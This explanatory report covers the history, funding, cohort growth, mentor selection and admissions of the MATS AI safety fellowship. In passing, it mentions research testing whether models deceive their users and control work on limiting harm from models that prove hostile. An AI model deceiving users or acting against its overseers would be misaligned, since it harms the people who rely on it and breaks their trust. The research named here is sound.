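# Ryan Kidd and the growth of the MATS AI safety research program

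## What is MATS, and what part did Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith play in it?

MATS is a nonprofit research fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety. Several times a year, it brings newcomers (fellows) to offices in Berkeley and London and pairs them with established researchers (mentors). The name originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. Ryan Kidd, a physicist by training, is its chief executive, and Christian Smith is its chief operating officer. Both have worked on MATS since 2022, but neither started it.

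AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Alignment research, the part of the field that MATS grew out of, deals with the risk that a system learns goals its makers did not intend and pursues them competently. Some alignment researchers work with mathematics and argument, but many more run experiments on existing models, for instance to find the computations that produce an answer or to test whether a model will deceive its users.

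A fellow works full time on one such project. In the autumn 2026 program, which ran for ten weeks to December 4, MATS expected mentors to give each of their fellows at least an hour a week. A research manager employed by MATS helps the fellow plan the work. Halfway through, the fellow writes a report on the danger the project addresses, how the research might reduce it and what the project will produce. The fellow must have a tangible result by the end, and past fellows have presented theirs at a symposium. Fellows who show promise can apply for an extension, which normally lasts six months, with the possibility of another six. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply and arranges $7,680 a month for their stipend and housing, plus $8,000 a month for computing.

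In a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd explained that fellows, who are not employees, get grants from a third party, while MATS supplies the housing, the office and the mentors.

### Why newcomers needed a way in

Nathan Labenz, who hosts that podcast and has donated to MATS, told Kidd that the program began because the field needed many people and universities did not teach the work. That slightly overstates the gap. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026 that Daniel Filan, who later ran mentor selection at MATS, likes to say he was the first person to start a PhD in AI safety, at the University of California, Berkeley. Still, the entry requirements for the summer of 2022 suggest that most universities offered little training in the subject. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022), in *SERI ML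 Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, did not require a degree in AI safety. They asked for technical research experience in almost any science, and for knowledge of the field equal to a course run by EA Cambridge, a local group of effective altruists (people who try to direct money and careers to where they do most good).

In the same announcement, the organisers explained why a reading list was not enough. They called alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not agreed on which agendas were promising, and thought that newcomers learned fastest by working one to one with somebody already doing the research. They also believed that many capable people stayed out because they knew no possible mentors, had no peers to talk to, could not spare the time or disliked the risk. They gave no evidence of how many people this described. To address these problems, they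 offered supervision, shared housing and offices, $6,000 for a training stage and $16,000 for a summer of research.

The program was less good at limiting the risk to applicants. They had to complete four weeks of part-time reading and a two-week trial project before they could count on the eight weeks in Berkeley. A commenter on the announcement, electroswing, pointed out that a summer job falling through is a serious setback for a student, so the format might put off the cautious people the organisers wanted to reach.

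### The pilot

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop started MATS in the autumn of 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford group concerned with threats to human survival. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the only mentor. In December the three announced the program under their forum names in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021), and reported that a trial had been running for six weeks. For the final exercise, each participant explained and extended an earlier piece of alignment writing, usually a forum post. MIRI noted the resulting series in its newsletter. Open Philanthropy, a large grant maker, funded the pilot with $195,000 through a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

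Kidd took part in the pilot, which had no open applications. The organisers drew on people nominated from the Cambridge course, and by Kidd's count about five did the two-month research phase. The trial before the research phase must have been larger, since the organisers expected 10 to 15 posts, one per person. That would also explain why BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, the summary of a January 2026 interview with Kidd, describes MATS as growing from 15 scholars. During the research phase Kidd went to Berkeley, met the organisers and gave them a list of recommendations. They invited him to help run the next round.

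The signatures on the next two announcements show roughly when the handover happened. Kidd, Warlop and Zhang signed the first, on April 27, 2022. Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) called for winter applicants in the second, *SERI MATS Program*, on October 8. By then Zhang had left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Smith had joined. Warlop left soon afterwards. Kidd picked the mentors for summer 2022, the first full-scale program, which had about thirty fellows. He says he became the "driving force" behind strategy around the middle of that year.

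### Founders or not

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, "I didn't found MATS. I didn't co-found MATS." He credited Warlop and Zhang, and said his own contribution was scaling the program. But a copy of the MATS team page from November 24, 2026 lists both Kidd and Smith as co-founders.

Another of Kidd's remarks in the same answer mostly reconciles the two. He said that he and Smith "refounded" MATS as a separate nonprofit because it had grown too big for its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts and holds donations for a project without charitable status, and takes legal responsibility for how the project spends them. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI was its fiscal sponsor until 2024. MATS Research Inc. is now a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, so it can take donations directly but has to limit its political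 advocacy. It also controls a British company, MATS Research UK Ltd.

Kidd and Smith can fairly call themselves founders of that corporation. But the program was about two years old by then, so an unexplained "Co-Founder of MATS" on a team page will mislead most readers about who started it.

Kidd is the only source for the reason for the split, but the growth in funding makes it believable. BERI's share of the pilot money was $195,000. By November 2023 it was handling a round of $2,641,368, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Other organizations still handled money for MATS after the split. BERI passed another $1.5 million to the new corporation between January and June 2024. A second charity, AI Safety Support, had received $732,631 for the winter 2023–24 program,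 according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* (2023), and it continued to receive money for MATS after independence. That money included a total of $3.1 million recorded in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024).

### Who does what

Kidd earned his PhD at the University of Queensland, where he also ran an effective altruism group for three or four years. He then did independent alignment research for SERI. Smith studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, did research at CERN, worked in operations at several organisations and ran educational programs.

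The two men's roles at MATS seem to reflect their backgrounds. Kidd has handled strategy and outside relations. He built the first process for choosing mentors, got to know the grant makers after moving to Berkeley, and regularly writes strategy memos for the staff. Judging by his title and earlier jobs, Smith is on the operations side. Kidd told Into AI Safety that both had insisted on things like a human resources department and a community health policy when some similar projects wanted as few restrictions as possible.

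Smith's part is otherwise hard to determine, partly because Kidd does so much of the public speaking. Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* lists eight podcasts, panels and talks between September 2023 and February 2026. This report has to rely on those appearances, so it probably gives Smith too little credit.

Kidd and Smith were co-executive directors at the start of 2026, and the team page still listed those titles in April. By November 24, Kidd was chief executive and president, and Smith was chief operating officer. A chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive, so on paper the two were no longer equals, though the change may mean less in practice. By November MATS also had a chief of staff, a head of people and a security lead, and the new titles could simply be part of a growing organisation adopting an ordinary corporate structure.

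### The board

The team page ends with the biographies of four directors from outside the staff. Michael Aird runs the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Abi Olvera, a former American diplomat, heads the group DC Abundance. Connor Campbell leads a biodefence company and chairs BlueDot Impact, the organisation that grew out of the Cambridge course. Buck Shlegeris is chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a profile in a database of nonprofits, also lists Aird and Olvera, as well as a third director, Joshua Jacobson, whose biography is not among the four.

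The board members know the field well, and some also have ties to the program or to Kidd. Shlegeris and his team mentor MATS fellows, and Campbell sits with Kidd on the board of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that Kidd and Smith co-founded. MATS needs a conflict-of-interest policy because of these ties, and it publishes one.

### The money

Most of MATS's money has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which supported every cohort from the pilot onwards. Its grants up to October 2024 total about $17 million. The grant described in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) was the first to go to MATS Research itself. The earlier grants all went through other organisations, including Conjecture, a London AI company that provided office space.

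| Awarded | Purpose | Recipient | Amount | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Pilot | BERI | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Apr 2022 | Second cohort | BERI | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2022 | London extension | Conjecture | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | Third cohort | BERI | $2,047,268 | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | Third cohort | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
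| 2023 | London extension | Conjecture | $245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | BERI | $428,942 | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2023 | Winter 2023–24 | BERI | $2,641,368 | Good Ventures |
| Nov 2023 | Winter 2023–24 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Good Ventures |
| May 2024 | Programs 6.0 and 7.0 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Good Ventures |
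| June 2024 | Programs 6.0 and 7.0 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2024 | Extension | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Good Ventures |

The two large grants arrived in November 2022, the same month that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to AI safety, went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times figure that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Recipients risked having to return much of it. Kidd says that MATS never took FTX money. The collapse still affected its fellows, because MATS had expected some of that winter's cohort to apply afterwards to the FTX Future Fund for research grants.

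Kidd calls MATS one of the few projects from the free-spending summer of 2022 to survive. He credits its careful management and, more importantly, the fact that he studied how Open Philanthropy made decisions and built a mentor selection process around the same expert advisers. Both may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that MATS's main donor was still solvent.

MATS has, if anything, become more dependent on that donor. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied $20.0 million, or 96%, of the $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS lists for 2025. The next largest donors were BERI, with $450,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $289,000. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, pressed Kidd on whether a program so reliant on one funder simply picks the research that funder likes. Kidd conceded that in the early days the grant managers discussed with MATS what kinds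 of research they wanted to support. He said that for at least the last two and a half years they have trusted MATS to decide, and that the smaller donors have been choosier.

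## How did MATS grow from a pilot group to three cohorts a year in Berkeley and London?

MATS grew from about five fellows and one mentor in the pilot to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It ran two programs a year from 2023 to 2025 and added a third in 2026.

Most of the counts below come from MATS's cohort pages *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2023*, *Winter 2024* and *Summer 2025*. The rounded figures for summer 2024 come from *Guang-Yuan Hao*, a MATS profile of a researcher. For winter 2024–25, MATS gave only the number of fellows it expected to accept. The summer 2026 figures come from Longterm Wiki's copy of a MATS page. Blank cells mark unconfirmed figures, including the size of the autumn 2026 cohort, for which MATS lists dates and terms but no number of fellows.

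| Cohort | Dates of main program | Fellows | Mentors | Sites | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | From autumn 2021 | About 5 | 1 | Berkeley | 2 months, after online training |
| Summer 2022 | | 31 | 7 | Berkeley | 8 weeks, after 5 online |
| Winter 2022–23 | | 58 | 17 | Berkeley | 2 months, after 6 weeks online |
| Summer 2023 | | 60 | 15 | Berkeley | 8 weeks, after 4 online |
| Winter 2023–24 | | 63 | 20 | Berkeley | 10 weeks |
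| Summer 2024 | June 17–Aug 23, 2024 | About 90 | 40 | Berkeley | 10 weeks |
| Winter 2024–25 | Jan 6–Mar 14, 2025 | 80 (planned) | | Berkeley | 10 weeks |
| Summer 2025 | June 16–Aug 22, 2025 | 98 | 57 | Berkeley, London | 10 weeks |
| Winter 2026 | Jan–Mar 2026 | | | Berkeley, London | 12 weeks |
| Summer 2026 | June–Aug 2026 | 120 | 100 | Berkeley, London | 12 weeks |
| Autumn 2026 | Sept 28–Dec 4, 2026 | | | Berkeley, London | 10 weeks |
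| Winter 2027 | Jan 19–Apr 10, 2027 | | | Berkeley, London | 12 weeks |

### Has MATS doubled every year?

Kidd has said that it has. The claim is roughly right for staff and mentors, and wrong for fellows.

| Measure | Start | Latest | Multiple | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the summer program | 31 (2022) | 120 (2026) | 3.9 | 40% |
| Programs per year | 2 (2023) | 3 (2026) | 1.5 | 14% |
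| Fellows per year | 118 (2023) | About 178 (2025) | 1.5 | 23% |
| Mentors in the summer program | 7 (2022) | 100 (2026) | 14.3 | 94% |
| Staff | 3 (April 2022) | About 70 (Nov 2026) | 23 | About 100% |
| Grants from the main donor | $5.05 million (2022) | $20.0 million (2025) | 4.0 | 58% |

The last column gives the constant yearly growth rate that would turn the first figure into the second. For summer fellows, 120 divided by 31 is 3.9, and the fourth root of 3.9 is 1.40, or 40% growth a year. Fellows per year counts each winter program in the year its fellows were in Berkeley, so 2023 is 58 plus 60 and 2025 is 80 plus 98. The grant figures show money awarded in a calendar year, some of it for later programs, so they only roughly track the budget.

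The program nearly doubled once, from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to about 60 in winter 2022–23, and then stayed at about 60 for three rounds. Money was part of the reason, since in winter 2023–24 MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted.

The staff figure matches Kidd's claim best but is also the least reliable. The starting count of three covers only the people who signed the April 2022 announcement, and others may have been helping. If the starting count were five, the rate would be 78%. The latest count is the number of staff profiles on MATS's team page.

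Mentor numbers rose much faster than fellow numbers, so the program went from more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022 to 1.2 in summer 2026. Fellows still don't necessarily have a mentor nearly to themselves, because some mentors, such as those from Anthropic, share one application and often supervise projects together. Each of them presumably counts separately in the ratio.

MATS reported 446 fellows to date in January 2026, when it advertised that year's summer program, and 527 by May. The difference of 81 is probably close to the size of the winter 2026 cohort. Together with the 120 summer fellows, that makes about 200 for the first two programs of 2026. To double the 2025 figure of 178, the autumn program would have needed about 155 fellows, far more than any earlier cohort. The annual number of fellows therefore probably grew quickly in 2026 without doubling.

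The totals are less reliable over longer periods. The cohorts from the pilot to summer 2025 add up to about 485 places, not 446, perhaps because some people took part twice. One staff member, for example, worked on projects in both the third and seventh programs. In late 2024, though, MATS said it had supported 344 scholars, and adding the next two cohorts would give 522. MATS must have counted more generously in 2024, perhaps by including people who did only the online training. Its most recent total, in its call for winter 2027 applicants, is 631.

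### What changed along the way

MATS shortened the online training to four weeks in summer 2023 and dropped it for most fellows in winter 2023–24. Applicants to work with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, still did a month of remote study and a short research project before the final decision. Other fellows discussed AI safety strategy instead, and the time in Berkeley grew from eight weeks to ten. For most fellows, an offer now meant a place in Berkeley, which removed much of the risk that electroswing had complained about in 2022.

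In winter 2023–24 MATS also used the whole of Lighthaven, an events campus in Berkeley, and replaced its coaches with research managers, who checked in with fellows every week and gave mentors structured reports. The coaching service, called Scholar Support, had started a year earlier. In summer 2023, according to MATS, 49 of the 60 fellows met a coach at least once, and those who did averaged 3.4 hours of coaching over the whole program. Fellows valued the help at $3,705 on average, but the median was only $750, so a few people must have found it extremely useful.

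Research managers are one reason the staff grew faster than the cohorts. The November 2026 team page lists at least 28 of them, about one for every four fellows in a cohort the size of summer 2026. They also look after fellows in the extension.

At the start of 2026, MATS lengthened the main program from ten weeks to twelve. The longer program and a larger cohort raised the amount of supervised research in the summer program by almost half, from 980 fellow-weeks in 2025 to 1,440 in 2026. The first autumn program followed on September 28, as part of what MATS described as a move to three fellowships a year to "expand capacity for AI safety research and talent development." The main programs took up 20 weeks of 2025, and those from summer 2026 to winter 2027 take up 34, so MATS takes more fellows and gets more use out of its offices and staff.

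MATS also plans a residency for senior researchers. It has appointed a program lead, a professor of AI at Lancaster University who used to be a senior research manager in its London office. The residency would be a change for MATS, which was built around newcomers, because senior researchers need supervision much less than they need colleagues, computing and time.

### London

MATS first used London for its extension. Conjecture provided the first office there, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. In its 2024 announcement, LISA listed Kidd and Smith among a team of six. Its tenants at the time included the MATS extension, the ARENA training program, BlueDot Impact, and two research companies founded by MATS alumni, Apollo Research and Leap Labs.

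Open Philanthropy also paid for much of this. Its *London Initiative for Safe AI* records £640,000 over two years for the shared office, and the funder added £1,268,000 for general support in March 2025. LISA is a separate British charity, so these grants are in addition to the money that went to MATS.

London was useful partly because some mentors lived in Britain or in a convenient time zone, and partly because of American immigration rules. For the winter 2024–25 program, MATS told foreign fellows to come on a B-1 business visa, which allowed up to 180 days, or under the visa waiver for certain countries, which allowed 90. A ten-week program fits within either limit, but a four-month extension brings the total to about 190 days, which exceeds both. Britain let fellows come for up to six months of independent research.

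Even so, London was not quite as dominant as MATS has suggested. On its winter 2023–24 cohort page, MATS says that most extension fellows continued at LISA, but in a retrospective on the same extension, which ran from April to July 2024, it put the share at 45%. Another 45% worked remotely, many of them citing visas or personal circumstances, and 11% worked at FAR Labs, an office in Berkeley. Of those who signed up for LISA, 58% used the office regularly, 25% less often and 17% little or not at all.

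MATS had two research managers in London by then. Matthew Wearden, its second employee in Britain, built the small team into an established office. He had managed projects at the trading firm Jane Street and is now MATS's interim head of growth and a director of the British company. At least 14 people on the November 2026 team page work in Britain, eight of them as research managers.

The main program seems to have reached London in 2025. In a March notice for that summer, MATS (2025) listed both Berkeley and London as sites, but its forum post for the same round still described the program as operating in Berkeley. The job listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* described London as an office for the fellows of a few British mentors and a fallback for people who could not get an American visa. MATS also held its first London symposium in 2026.

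Berkeley still takes most of the fellows. Those refused entry to the United States can use London as a fallback only if they can enter Britain without MATS's help, because MATS now sponsors American J-1 exchange visas but offers no visa support for Britain.

### The extension phase

The extension starts about two weeks after the main program. Fellows continue the same research with less contact with their mentors, which is why many fellows in the 2024 extension found research managers more helpful than during the main program. Almost all had applied because ten weeks was enough time to make progress on a project but not to finish it.

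Getting into the MATS extension used to be harder. In 2024 a fellow needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and a grant from an outside funder, usually Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied that spring, or 72%. For summer 2025 it based its decisions largely on the endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan. It also lengthened the extension from four months to between six and twelve. MATS now arranges the funding itself and accepts more than 80% of applicants.

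The share of each cohort that stays on for the extension rose from 43% (26 people) after summer 2023 to 57% (36 people) in the next cohort, and to about 75% by January 2026. If MATS was then accepting about 80% of applicants to the extension, more than 90% of fellows must have been applying.

The extension has become the larger part of the program. A fellow who takes the default six months spends about twice as long in the extension as in the twelve-week main program. If three cohorts a year each had 120 fellows, and 90 from each stayed for six months, MATS would be supporting about 135 extension fellows at any one time, more than in the main program.

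According to the 2024 retrospective, about 75% of the fellows in the extension published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. Five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 fellows answered a follow-up survey. Three of them had no job, funding or degree place, and MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded. Because half the fellows did not answer, the true figures could be better or worse. MATS considered the unemployment partly its own failure and proposed more career coaching.

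### Stipends, computing and the cost of a fellow

MATS pays less per week than it did at the start, though the winter 2027 terms reverse much of the decrease. The weekly figures below treat a month as a twelfth of a year, except for winter 2027, when MATS pays three monthly stipends for twelve weeks.

| Program | Stipend | Per week | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | $16,000 for research phase | $2,000 | |
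| Summer 2023 | $40 an hour | $1,600 | |
| Winter 2023–24 | $30 an hour | $1,200 | |
| Winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 | $12,000 | $1,200 | |
| Summer 2026 | $15,000 | $1,250 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | About $1,150 | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | $6,400 a month | $1,600 | Up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month |

MATS deliberately cut pay to $30 an hour. It had asked its alumni what they would have accepted, and their average answer was $13.50 an hour, with 35% willing to come for nothing. The survey may have understated the pay people needed, because it left out those who had turned the program down over money, and the alumni already knew how useful the program had been to them. But the saving paid for about 18 more places in a cohort of 63.

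Computing has since become the larger expense. On its home page, MATS advertises a winter 2027 stipend of $19,200, plus $24,000 in computing for non-technical work or up to $48,000 for technical projects.

The stipend and computing therefore cost $43,200 to $67,200 for the main program. Housing is harder to estimate. The extension's $7,680 a month includes housing, and is $1,280 more than the monthly stipend for winter 2027 and $2,680 more than the autumn one. If that difference covers housing, three months of it might cost $4,000 to $8,000, for a direct cost of roughly $47,000 to $75,000 per fellow before meals, travel, office space and staff. A six-month extension at mid-2026 rates adds $94,000, for a total of $141,000 to $169,000.

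These are upper estimates, because many fellows will not use their full computing budgets. In 2025 MATS received about $117,000 in donations for each fellow it took on, and that had to cover staff and offices too. Unless fellows leave much of their computing budgets unspent, MATS will need more money per fellow under the new terms, and it will have more fellows to fund.

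## How does MATS choose its mentors, research tracks and fellows?

Mentors largely decide what MATS works on, because they set the projects' direction and choose which applicants to accept. MATS chooses mentors mainly based on ratings from outside experts. In its account of the winter 2024–25 round, MATS called this a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects.

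### Choosing the mentors

After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned an advisory board for mentor selection. For the winter 2024–25 round, the staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the mentor selection committee had between 20 and 40 members by January 2026.

In that first round, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS planned to take 80. Advisers mainly rated applicants whose research they understood. They gave each applicant a score from 1 to 10, suggested a number of fellows, and declared any conflict of interest. The median applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, then picked some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. The opinions of past fellows and research managers also affected how many fellows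 returning mentors got.

MATS applied these rules flexibly, letting in one late applicant who was very prominent in the field. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and MATS ended up with 77 fellows even after going to its waiting list. Kidd said in January 2026 that MATS still had minimum requirements for mentors and made some "diversity picks", partly because the committee as a whole might be biased.

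He has reason to worry about that. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers, and at least five of them have also been MATS mentors: Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Marius Hobbhahn. Shlegeris and another adviser, Michael Aird, now sit on MATS's board. MATS disregarded advisers' ratings of themselves, but advisers could still favour research like their own. The results of that round don't obviously show this. Half the advisers worked on interpretability, yet it had the lowest acceptance rate of any subject.

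MATS originally kept all its advisers' names secret. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd compares the system to anonymous peer review and says that advisers who feared a public backlash would give less honest ratings. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected that outsiders could not check a chain of trust from summary statistics about the advisers' fields. He suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named. MATS did roughly that, and only two of the original 12 asked to stay anonymous. It also named five advisers who joined for summer 2025, but the advisers' individual ratings are not public.

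Competition for mentor places has increased. In the comments under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd wrote that MATS accepted 100% of prospective mentors in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. The first figure doesn't mean much, because Kidd chose that summer's seven mentors himself. MATS accepted 38 of 87 applicants (44%) for winter 2024–25 and about half of 115 for summer 2025, so most of the recent drop came in the winter 2026 round.

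### What the mentors work on

The table shows how MATS divided its research in winter 2024–25 and the rough shares Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 for the program running at the time. His figures add up to 102%.

| Subject | What researchers do | Mentors applied, 2024–25 | Mentors accepted | Fellows | Share, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Test what models can do and how they tend to behave, especially where either could be dangerous | 14 | 8 | 17 (22%) | 27% |
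| Interpretability | Work out how a model's internal computations produce its answers | 24 | 7 | 18 (23%) | 26% |
| Oversight and control | Supervise capable models, and limit the harm they could do if they turned out to be hostile | 18 | 11 | 24 (31%) | 18% |
| Agency | Study how agents form goals, cooperate and come into conflict; Kidd also includes AI sentience | 15 | 6 | 10 (13%) | 12% |
| Governance | Design rules for AI and ways to enforce them | 15 | 6 | 8 (10%) | 10% |
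| Security | Protect models and the computers they run on from theft and tampering | | | | 9% |

Many mentors work at the best-known organisations in the field. For oversight and control, Kidd named Shlegeris's team at Redwood Research, Perez and Sam Marks at Anthropic, and Victoria Krakovna at Google DeepMind. For interpretability, he named Nanda at Google DeepMind, Sharkey at the startup Goodfire, and researchers from two smaller groups, Timaeus and Simplex, whose work he considered less likely to succeed. Evaluations mentors came from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Patrick Butlin of Eleos AI and Kyle Fish of Anthropic supervised work on AI sentience, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, mentored with his nonprofit LawZero.

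MATS's subject mix is hard to compare with that of other programs. In December 2026, Pranjal Garg, who had been applying for jobs in the field, tried to map it. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) labels by theme the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly. A count of listings measures something different from Kidd's percentages, because a stream with a dozen fellows can count the same as a stream with one, and a subject can therefore have many listings but few people.

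### The mentors MATS dropped

In November 2025 a commenter named Jeremy complained under Kidd's post that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors working on the real problems in technical alignment. He thought their replacements were working on easy problems that would not help.

Kidd replied that Jeremy meant two particular people, that both did important research, and that the decision had been difficult. MATS had considered advice from its selection committee, which included experts in the two researchers' field, and feedback from past fellows. One of the two seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Both already had a lot of support from PIBBSS, a smaller fellowship that Kidd has described as backing "blue sky" research and to which he had directed $25,000. He had offered to help both of them hire.

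Jeremy confirmed that these were the two, admitted to not knowing the details, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation Jeremy had come across. But Jeremy did not accept the committee's advice as an excuse, arguing that deferring to a committee is an easy way to avoid responsibility. Jeremy thought a good excuse would be a defence of the research priorities themselves, and credited Kidd and his staff with offering one, but still disagreed with them and with most of the field.

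Jeremy is right about responsibility, because MATS picks the advisers, sets the cut-offs and decides when to override them. Its choice of advisers could easily have mattered here, since only one of the 12 in winter 2024–25 worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Jeremy probably had something like this in mind.

Jeremy's claim that MATS removed nearly all such mentors looks exaggerated, unless he defines a real problem so narrowly that two people do most of the work on it. MATS accepted six of the 15 agency researchers who applied for winter 2024–25, a higher rate than for interpretability. But Kidd described "an increasing pivot" from theoretical to empirical mentors in the same discussion, so Jeremy was right about the direction of the change.

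### From subjects to tracks

Around the start of 2026, MATS began sorting its streams by type of work instead of by subject. Kidd explained that the old categories reflected theories about how to make AI safe, while the new ones reflect fellows' daily work and who is suited to it. Someone good at running experiments on language models might do equally well in control or interpretability, and can now apply to both through one Empirical track.

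MATS began with five tracks. It had seven by autumn 2026, when the Biosecurity track and the Founding and Field-Building track first ran. The table below counts the named streams in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* for winter 2027. Some streams belong to more than one track.

| Track | Work | Streams | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Machine-learning experiments on control, interpretability, oversight, evaluations and robustness | 34 | Anthropic, Redwood Research, Nanda |
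| Policy and Governance | Regulation, institutions and the technology needed to enforce rules | 11 | Safe AI Forum, AVERI |
| Biosecurity | Detecting and defending against engineered diseases, and testing biological AI for dangerous abilities | 9 | SecureBio AI, Fourth Eon Biosecurity |
| Theory | The mathematics and philosophy of agency, alignment and safe reasoning | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Richard Ngo |
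| Founding and Field-Building | Starting new AI safety organisations and programs | 6 | Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, Habryka |
| Strategy and Forecasting | Predicting how AI will develop and what that means for safety | 4 | Civilizational Alignment |
| Systems Security | Protecting model weights, chips and computing clusters | 4 | SL5 Task Force |

Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution several reasons why MATS does so little governance research. The San Francisco Bay Area is a centre for technical work, and GovAI, RAND and Horizon already ran larger governance programs elsewhere. The committee has also tended to rate governance researchers lower, although it includes many people from that field. Kidd suspects that good governance research is harder to do because it is less clear what anyone could act on. He also argued that governments can't require companies to use technical solutions until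 those solutions are ready, and that companies will adopt safety measures more readily if research makes them cheaper.

The low ratings may matter less than he suggested. In winter 2024–25 MATS accepted 40% of governance applicants and 29% of interpretability applicants, though its diversity picks may have raised the governance rate. Governance was a small part of that program largely because its mentors had small groups. The six governance mentors had eight fellows between them, while the seven interpretability mentors had 18.

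Kidd also said that governance's share had stayed about the same for two years. This is true if his January figure of 10% counts fellows, since their earlier share was also 10%. If it counts mentors, the share had fallen from 16%. By winter 2027, Policy and Governance had about a fifth of the named streams. Its share of fellows could be much lower, because Anthropic's mentors belong to a single stream.

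### One applicant's route

According to MATS, the general application for winter 2027 closed on September 6, 2026. It took a few hours and included two long answers, the names of two referees, and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical track applicants who passed this stage then took one or two standard assessments of research judgement and technical skill. The coding assessment took three to five hours. Applicants to the other tracks did not take these assessments.

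Those who got through then chose and ranked streams, answering separate questions for each. In October and early November the mentors reviewed their applicants, often with interviews or further tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS matched the two sets of rankings and sent offers by mid-November.

Mentors look for different things in candidates. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, one agent foundations mentor describes a candidate's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A biosecurity stream in the autumn 2026 program wanted people who would contact companies and build prototypes themselves.

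Nanda selects candidates separately, through the most demanding process MATS describes. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked candidates to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and then write up what they had learned. The best 32 or so would do five weeks of paid online work, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight would go on to the main program in January 2026. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list notice, describes another five-week online phase for the next round. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda could not take.

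Applying widely can take a lot of time even without Nanda's exercise. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a candidate who spent 31 hours on applications for summer 2024 and had nine interviews in one week, which was more than most people did.

### How many get in

In summer 2022, MATS accepted 33% of applicants. For summer 2025, according to Kidd, it accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first stage and about 7% of those who completed every stage. Those rates and a cohort of 98 fellows imply roughly 2,300 initial applications and 1,400 completed ones.

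MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 5.7% of applicants received offers in summer 2026, so the rate has not kept falling.

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview, or otherwise considered further | 519 | 23.6% |
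| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had selected the Empirical track, though some of them had selected others too.

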